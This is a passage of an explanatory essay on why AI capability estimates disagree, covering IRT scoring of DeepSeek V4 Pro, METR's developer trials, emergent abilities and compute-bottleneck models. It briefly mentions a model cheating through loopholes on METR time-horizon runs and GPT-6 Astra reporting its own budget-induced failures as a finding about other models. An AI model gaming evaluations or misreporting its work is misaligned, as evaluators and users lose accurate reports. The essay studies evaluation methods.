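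The shorter gap comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rather than DeepSeek's own measurements. V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model 2.2 months older, on that index. This was the smallest gap in the paper's record.

### From test results to months

CAISI's comparison covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, nine of which appear in its results for V4 Pro. A plain average of scores would penalise models that took harder tests. To allow for this, CAISI used item response theory (IRT), the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. It chose the simplest version, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the same formula for the chance of success:

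*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting the statistical model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the record of which AI models solved which tasks. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted success rates unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

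The formula also implies that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(*θ* − *δ*). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities, whatever the task. CAISI converts abilities into points, with 200 points tripling the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, about 99%.

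Scores on whole benchmarks make the gap look smaller, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are the easy kind and half are the hard kind. V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%, which is less than a fourfold difference in odds. Their actual scores on one of CAISI's benchmarks, a set of abstract puzzles, were 46% and 79%.

The gap in months is the time since the leading American models first reached V4 Pro's level of ability. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points on CAISI's scale, the American frontier gained 460 points, or about 54 a month, in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out the day before V4 Pro. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95% margin of 28 points either way, which is only about half a month at that rate and far too small to explain why one estimate is two months and the other eight.

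### Three benchmarks account for most of the gap

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months before V4 Pro and scored 999 on CAISI's scale, 199 points more than V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had matched that score, CAISI would have reported a much shorter gap, so the difference between the two models' scores largely explains the disagreement.

CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. The weights below assume that it counted only the nine benchmarks in its results table.

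| Benchmark | Tasks | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 20% | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 20% | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 10% | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software faults | 10% | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | 10% | 74% | 72% |
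| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 6.7% | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 94% |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but only by one to five percentage points. It loses by 14 to 17 points on the first three, which carry half the weight. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 87.2%. If the three domains they cover count equally, Opus leads by about half a point. Either way, an evaluator using only these six would have judged the two models about equal.

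DeepSeek's report leaned towards tasks that V4 Pro does well. According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter's summary, V4 Pro scored 93.5% to Opus 4.6's 88.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 89.8% to 75.3% on a set of olympiad mathematics questions. DeepSeek also published some poor results, such as V4 Pro's 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

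These results fit badly with a single ability score. Under CAISI's formula, a model with more ability is more likely to succeed at every task. The fitted scores give Opus 4.6 about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task, so it should have done better in mathematics too. Instead, it did slightly worse on all three tests. Chance may explain some of this, since the differences are small. Still, V4 Pro seems to have been about level with Opus in mathematics and science and well behind in hacking, porting programs and abstract puzzles. Its score of 800 is an average over these areas, so it depends on how much weight each one gets.

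### How reliable is the cyber result?

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. This works because the formula gives the model's chance of success on tasks it never attempted, if the difficulty of those tasks is known from other models' results. CAISI does not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted.

The number matters a good deal. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) measured the error from such shortcuts on a set of about 520 tasks for one AI agent:

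| Tasks run | Average error, random sample | Average error, IRT-based method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 points | 8.6 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

An error as large as those in the last two rows probably wouldn't erase the 14-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, but one as large as that in the first row might. Using more models can give better results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used answers from 192 models and predicted scores on safety benchmarks from only 1% to 3% of the questions.

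V4 Pro would still rank below Opus 4.6 even if there were a large error in the cyber score. With the five domains weighted equally, V4 Pro's average percentage is about eight points below Opus 4.6's. Without the cyber domain, it is about six points below.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 Pro on cyber tasks and found it behind, though by less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had V4 Pro carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at cyber tasks even when new. AISI treats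 the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

### The criticism of CAISI and its defence

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, their newsletter on open models, trace CAISI's large gap to the same three benchmarks. They point out that V4 Pro's cyber score was extrapolated, that PortBench is private to CAISI, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. They object more broadly that CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in richer software such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argue that such tests make it look as if AI can't port a program, although the software project Bun had just been ported from one language to another with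 a million lines of changes. They want evaluators to use each model's preferred scaffold and prompts.

CAISI's defence starts with its choice of tests. It committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not have picked benchmarks because V4 Pro did badly on them. It also included two held-out benchmarks, PortBench and a private part of ARC-AGI-2, which models are unlikely to have trained on. It ran V4 Pro on rented computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond and got 90%, against DeepSeek's 90.1%.

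That check is good evidence that CAISI was running the model properly, but it provides little evidence about the scaffold, because GPQA questions need only a written answer. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model must work through a scaffold, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI got 74%. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to its prompts, scaffold and token budget.

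Brand and Lambert are therefore probably right that CAISI's scores understate what the models can do. But better scaffolds would also raise the closed models' scores, so the gap would shrink only if the scaffolds helped V4 Pro more. Brand and Lambert offer no evidence of that, and Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

Equal token budgets are also only one way to make a comparison fair. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. For the same money, V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts for each one by Opus 4.5, which could matter to an attacker with a small budget.

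Choosing a test suite in advance prevents one kind of bias but doesn't make the suite representative. CAISI chose to make cyber tasks a fifth of its score. A government agency concerned with national security has good reason to care about them, but a company choosing a model to answer science questions might give them no weight.

### Public and private benchmarks

CAISI's results suggest that V4 Pro does worse on tasks it could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?* looks for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks and many models. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. The gap was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones. CAISI's eight-month estimate and the shorter ones fall within or near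 these ranges.

One explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar material, which would make the figure from private tests more reliable. However, several biases may exaggerate that figure. Evaluators have to send their questions to a closed model's developer to test the model, so supposedly private questions may leak to closed developers more than to open ones. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics benchmark, which it had funded. Evaluators also often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro itself, but leaks could still affect its ARC-AGI-2 comparison.

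Training on public tests can't be the whole explanation for V4 Pro's results. CAISI's hacking challenges come from an existing training platform, so CAISI does not count them as held-out, yet V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by almost as much on them as on the two held-out benchmarks. All three benchmarks are also harder for the models than most others in the suite. In mathematics, both models score above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference.

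### How the counting rule changes the number of months

The research group Epoch AI also uses a method based on IRT to combine many benchmarks into its own index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had no score for V4 Pro, so this figure describes open models in general.

Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up is generous. Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, using the same models and scores, the average gap rose from four months to six.

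A second difficulty is that the frontier advances in jumps. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the best closed models stayed near that level until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. It could correctly be described as either "slightly better than an eight-month-old model" or "five months behind". CAISI drew trend lines through the leading models, which smooths out such plateaus, but its comparison with GPT-5 is still affected by them.

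Some of the published figures also measure different gaps. CAISI compares American with Chinese models, whereas Epoch's four months is the gap between open and closed models from any country. When Epoch compared the two countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, which is close to CAISI's eight. Over almost the same period, Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at only three months, probably in part because American companies such as Meta had released some of the best open models.

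### When can IRT rankings be trusted?

Psychologists developed IRT for exams that many people take. AI evaluators usually have few models and many questions, and the models often fall into clusters of similar ability. To see how much this matters, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks. Their paper, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few models or abilities did not follow a bell curve.

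Studies of real benchmarks also show that the number of models matters. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models into two random groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions from each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used IRT with only 18 models to work out which questions resemble each other. The results changed a great deal with the choice of models, and for many benchmarks the correlation was well below 0.6. CAISI used 35 models, which is much closer to 18 than to 500.

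Poor estimates of difficulty could stretch or shrink the 199 points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, but could hardly reverse their order, because the one-parameter version always ranks models that attempt the same tasks by their weighted number of successes, whatever the difficulties. The estimates matter more when models took different tasks, because their scores can then be compared only through the difficulties. V4 Pro's cyber score depends on the estimates in this way. So does the comparison with GPT-5, and therefore the eight-month figure, if GPT-5 took a different selection of the 16 benchmarks.

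### The gap in late 2026

Newer open models have since overtaken V4 Pro, but estimates of their lag still vary with the tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

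Raschka's count goes up by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days in the count have passed since then. Two writers could therefore correctly cite 64 and 93 days for the same model on the same index.

Estimates of the lag are longer for cyber tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi was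 about five months behind on these tasks when its weights came out, compared with two months on Raschka's general index.

AISI tracks the cyber gap because it shows how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities. For that purpose, five to seven months is a better guide than two, although the gap doesn't account for stronger models that companies have not released.

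## Does the epidemic explanation carry over to AI evaluations?

The explanation carries over only in part. In the school example, two analysts could study the same case totals and give opposite advice because five conditions held together:

1. Both analysts used the same data.
2. Both models fitted the data about equally well.
3. The models assumed different values for something the data did not show, namely how much infection took place inside schools.
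4. A threshold lay between those values.
5. The outbreak would respond differently to closing schools on each side of the threshold.

If the analysts use different data, that may fully explain their disagreement. If one model fits much better, they can drop the other. If they can determine every relevant quantity from the data, they don't need to make assumptions. If no threshold lies between their two readings, they disagree only about a matter of degree. This last condition distinguishes a dynamical threshold from a decision threshold.

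The table applies the conditions to the school example, the two AI disputes of 2026 and four further cases.

| Case | Same data? | Similar fit? | Unobserved quantity fixed by assumption? | Threshold between the readings? | System behaves differently on each side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | Yes | Yes | Yes: infection inside schools | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Not comparable | Yes: what the model would have done without cheating | Yes: a rival's score | No |
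| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Not comparable | No: the weights are a choice | No | No |
| AI coding tools in early and late 2025 | No | Not comparable | Yes: the effect on tasks that developers held back | Yes: no time saved | No |
| Benchmark scores and graded work | No | Not comparable | No | No | No |
| Sudden "emergent" abilities | Yes | Both scores are correct | No | Yes: the scoring rule creates it | Disputed |
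| Computing power and labour in AI research | Yes | Partly | Yes: computing power used for research | Yes | Yes, in theory |

Sol is fairly similar to the school example because METR's three estimates came from one set of runs and fell on both sides of the 16 hours for Sol's rival, Mythos Preview. But each scoring rule changes which runs count as successes before METR fits its curve, so the rules are not competing explanations of the same successes and failures, and a closer fit would not show that a rule was right. Also, nothing is known to change abruptly at 16 hours or at any other point between 11 and 71, although a model with a true horizon of 71 hours can do more than one with a horizon of 11.

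The epidemic explanation fits the DeepSeek V4 Pro case much less well, because the estimates of the model's lag used different tests. CAISI also chose how much weight to give each skill, and no measurement could prove that choice wrong, whereas swabs could show that an analyst had assumed the wrong amount of infection inside schools.

### Two trials of AI coding tools

Estimates with opposite signs look like a plain contradiction, and METR's trials of AI coding tools produced them. Experienced open-source developers described each task before starting it. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task, and they recorded how long it took. METR (2026) gives these results:

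| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and all three include a 5% slowdown. But we can't conclude that nothing changed. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the samples are treated as independent, a shift as large as either of the two would occur by chance only 2% to 3% of the time.

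Several things changed between the two trials. Developers had newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a whole task. Most of the participants were new and came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI may well have slowed developers down in early 2025 and sped them up later that year, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

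The later trial has a more serious problem because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a developer's 100 tasks and 40% on the other 40. The average saving per task is 19%. If the developer holds back 30 of the tasks with the 40% saving, the average for the remaining 70 is only 10%.

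For this reason, METR thinks its later figures are probably a lower bound on the benefit. It also distrusts the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once, since they often worked on something else while an agent was busy. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

The question of how much the missing tasks matter concerns a single dataset, so it is closer to the epidemic example than the change between the two trials is. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous writer TFD (2026) found a saving of 6% across all the data METR released from the later trial, and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would save more than about an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest savings, which gave about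 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure and does not offer it as a best guess.

Whether the saving is 6% or 20% depends on something nobody observed. AI saves time under both estimates, but a company that needed a saving of 10% to justify the cost of the tools would buy them only under the 20% estimate. Zero is a natural place to draw a line, but it is still a decision threshold, because developers do not suddenly work differently when a tool goes from adding a minute to their work to saving them one.

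### Level on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. People graded the results by hand against the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Despite the 17-point gap, both models fell short of the standard on every task, as did the other four.

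Each percentage is the share of a checklist that a model met. In an earlier round in October, the previous versions of both models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the model. A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score does not mean that it is two-thirds of the way there. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a major finding about those models' abilities. An employee who made that mistake would have had to redo the work, however good the rest was.

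The index and the graded tasks are different data, and the models' ranking depends on which tests are counted. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The overall lead was also small by the index's own standards, since Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, equal to Astra's.

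A third set of tests gave the opposite result to Epoch's graded work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2 is thus level with, ahead of or behind Astra, depending on the tests.

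As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the mix of skills in the tests explains this without any threshold. Epoch's October round also had only 11 tasks, so scoring 20% instead of 80% on one of them would lower a model's average by more than five points. The 17-point gap is probably not all luck, but its exact size is unreliable.

Epoch does have a threshold, at 100% of the checklist, and both models are below it. That is why a gap of 17 points leaves the verdict unchanged, while a gap of two points near the threshold could change it. Until a model reaches the threshold, somebody must check and repair each piece of work, which uses up part of the time the model saved. Epoch has already removed one task from the evaluation, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

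### Thresholds that a scoring rule creates

A scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden change. The best-known argument about this concerns "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Wei and colleagues drew attention to them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, counts 137 examples in that paper's appendix. On a typical chart, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then their scores climb steeply. If abilities really appear this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

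In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the researchers' choice of score. Many of the tests count an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability *p*^*L*:

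| Chance that each token is right | All 5 right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 99%, the score on ten-token answers rises from 11% to 90%. A score that gave credit for each correct token would rise only from 80% to 99%. The point at which the ability seems to appear also depends on the length of the answer, so it is not a property of the model. To get half of its answers right, the model needs an 87% chance of getting each token right if the answers have five tokens, 93% if they have ten and nearly 97% if they have 20.

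Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 right. A 100-question test would then give a score of zero nine times out of ten, and the ability would look absent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the reported jumps disappeared when they used a smoother score or better statistics on the same outputs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable scores.

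The arithmetic is correct, but it may not explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already tried giving partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. The survey lists other tasks where the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

Smooth scores can also mislead. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues criticise the use of the Brier score for multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. If questions have four options, each equally likely to be correct, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, yet neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth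 curve could therefore show steady progress in models that still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues prefer to compare models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they report that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous scores are used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that pass-or-fail scores can create false jumps, so it looks only at continuous measures, such as the range of words a model uses. Several of these measures jumped together, which is harder to attribute to any one score. The models were small, though, and a reorganisation of their vocabulary is very different from the sudden arrival of a useful skill. *Agentic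 Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

When the scoring rule is responsible for the opposite conclusions, the case differs from the epidemic example, where the two school models can't both be right. An AI model can get 90% of its tokens right and 35% of its answers right, and anyone with the outputs can calculate both figures without making any assumptions.

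The strict score may also be the one that matters. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a password that is 90% correct is of little use. For such uses, a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 90% to 99% has become far more useful, even though nothing inside it changed abruptly. Evaluators should track the smooth score to foresee that change and the strict score to judge whether the model is useful yet.

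### Could AI research have a dynamical threshold?

The closest parallel to the epidemic example is a study of AI companies rather than a test of an AI model. It concerns a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods used to build AI, and the better systems that result improve those methods further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on whether it needs ever more computing power for experiments.

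Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with an equation for the quality of a company's algorithms, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

*F* is research effort, which combines labour and research compute. *φ* describes how progress affects later progress. If it is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. *θ* is a constant. Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let a company run more copies on the same computers, so research labour grows with *A* while the supply of compute stays fixed.

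How much the extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above 1, good ideas and careful design can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, researchers without enough compute soon have little to do. The next table applies Whitfill and Wu's formula for *F*, with equal weights on labour and compute, while holding compute fixed. Research effort starts at 1 in each row.

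| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1.1 | 13 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Progress can run away if *σ* is above 1 and *φ* + *λ* is more than 1. If *σ* is below 1, research effort eventually hits a ceiling, and progress can run away only if *φ* alone is more than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high *φ* implausible, because human researchers could then have set off runaway progress without AI. Suppose that *φ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.7. Once AI labour is plentiful, a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes their growth rate about 1.6 times as high if *σ* is above 1, but cuts it to about a third if *σ* is below 1. The two cases are different phases, just as growing and shrinking epidemics are.

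As with schools, the threshold is less sharp than it sounds. A hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 7.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.9 and 13-fold at 1.1. The long-run outcomes are completely different, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart for some time. Even at 0.9, there could be a very large burst of progress before compute became the limit.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on prices, because a company that wants to keep its costs down should use about *σ*% more compute per employee if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

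They ran the analysis in two ways. The first treats compute as a plain quantity. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an estimated *σ* of 2.58. The second assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grew, each experiment cost more even though compute got cheaper. This gives an estimated *σ* of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

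| Data and method | *σ*, plain compute | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two approaches thus put *σ* on opposite sides of 1 using the same observations, with opposite implications for runaway progress. The last row of the table contradicts Whitfill and Wu's statement that the first approach gave substitutes in every check they tried. Changing how they calculate the price of compute lowers *σ* from 2.58 to 0.89. The margins of error around 0.89 and around the estimate from 2020 onwards both include 1, so the first approach does not reliably place *σ* above 1.

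The second approach has a deeper weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so their assumption makes this number constant. The data therefore contain no variation in experiments from which to estimate how companies trade researchers against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has in fact changed.

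The quality of the fit can't settle which approach is correct. The first approach explains 86% of the variation in compute per employee and the second explains 98%, but the second uses training compute to explain a quantity that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. For the same reason, we should give little weight to their argument that adding training compute would have left *σ* unchanged if the first approach were correct.

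The study has nearly everything that the epidemic example has: one dataset, two fits that can't be told apart using the data, a missing quantity filled in by assumption, and a threshold between the two answers. But no one has observed the system on both sides of that threshold. The data end in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research up to then, so the difference between the phases comes from their equations.

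The formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also has to assume an elasticity between cognitive labour and other inputs. It fixes this at exactly 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. At that elasticity, progress runs away if the sum of *φ* and the product of *λ* and labour's weight exceeds 1. With the values of *φ* and *λ* used above, the sum is 0.99, so a small change in any of the three numbers would reverse the forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that experiments could hold back progress but leaves a full account of compute to later research.

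### Where the analogy helps and where it misleads

The analogy is strongest when a verdict depends on both a threshold and a quantity nobody observed. The right response is then to measure that quantity. For the school models that meant testing pupils with and without symptoms, and for Sol it means new runs with the loopholes closed. Ten more years of Whitfill and Wu's data would help little if they still had to guess how much compute went into research. In METR's developer trials, the missing quantity is the time saved on tasks that developers refused to submit.

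The analogy misleads when only a label changes, because "crossing a threshold" suggests that the model has become a different kind of thing. The remedy also differs, because people can replace a pass mark with several steps. A company could release a new model to a few customers at one score and to everyone at a higher one, so that a two-point error would never make the difference between no release and a full release.

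If a policy rests on a single threshold, however, the label can still determine whether a company releases a model. If the company is free to retest, it also has more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and its true score is on the wrong side of the threshold by one standard deviation of the test's random error. A single test will wrongly clear it about 16% of the time. If the company runs four independent tests and needs only one good result, the chance rises to about 50%. Wrongly releasing an open-weight model is permanent because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

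## How can a disagreement be traced to the choice that causes it?

Two teams that disagree can make their analyses alike, one step at a time, until they reach the same verdict. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since these resolve some disagreements without a new test.

### Do both teams mean the same thing?

The teams should first restate their claims in terms of one quantity and one threshold. The claims that DeepSeek V4 Pro is two months behind and that it is eight months behind can both be true if they are based on different sets of tests. Both sides can check a claim such as "V4 Pro scores below Claude Opus 4.6 on these nine benchmarks, with these weights."

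The football study shows what can happen without this step. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 29 teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors. Their estimates of how much dark skin multiplied a player's odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a study in which several epidemiologists analysed one data set, reports that sociologists later found four different interpretations of the football question. For example, one team might compare how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players are sent off, while another compares only players in the same position, and both could be right even if their answers differ.

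A question that sounds precise can have two answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, how its trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be true, because a rising share price increases the dollar value of each trade. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates.

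The teams must then confirm that they tested the same version of the model from the same provider, with the same scaffold, token budget and randomness setting. If anything differs, one team can rerun some of its tests with the other's settings.

### Exchange records and reproduce both results

The teams should exchange the record of every run, its score, and the code that produced the final number, because an average score leaves out most of what they need to compare. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), who review 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, note that reports containing only scores can hide scoring choices and failures on individual tasks. If the teams scored the same 1,000 runs and disagree about 30, they need to read only those 30.

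Each team then tries to reproduce the other's result exactly before changing anything, which catches plain mistakes. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers checked every team's code, and some teams' results and conclusions changed because the code contained mistakes or did not match the model the team intended.

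A written description of the method may not be enough to find the choice that caused a disagreement. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier study of the same question. With the data and a description of the methods, the agents matched at most about 1% of the figures exactly. With the original code, they matched everything except one significance marker, which the original paper had misprinted. Some of the difficulty came from undocumented choices. For example, the income data used the value 999,996 for people who had not answered, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how the original researchers had handled it.

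The agents still got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the figures when working from the methods alone. That may be good enough when a result is far from any threshold, but not when a small difference would change the verdict.

### Change one choice at a time

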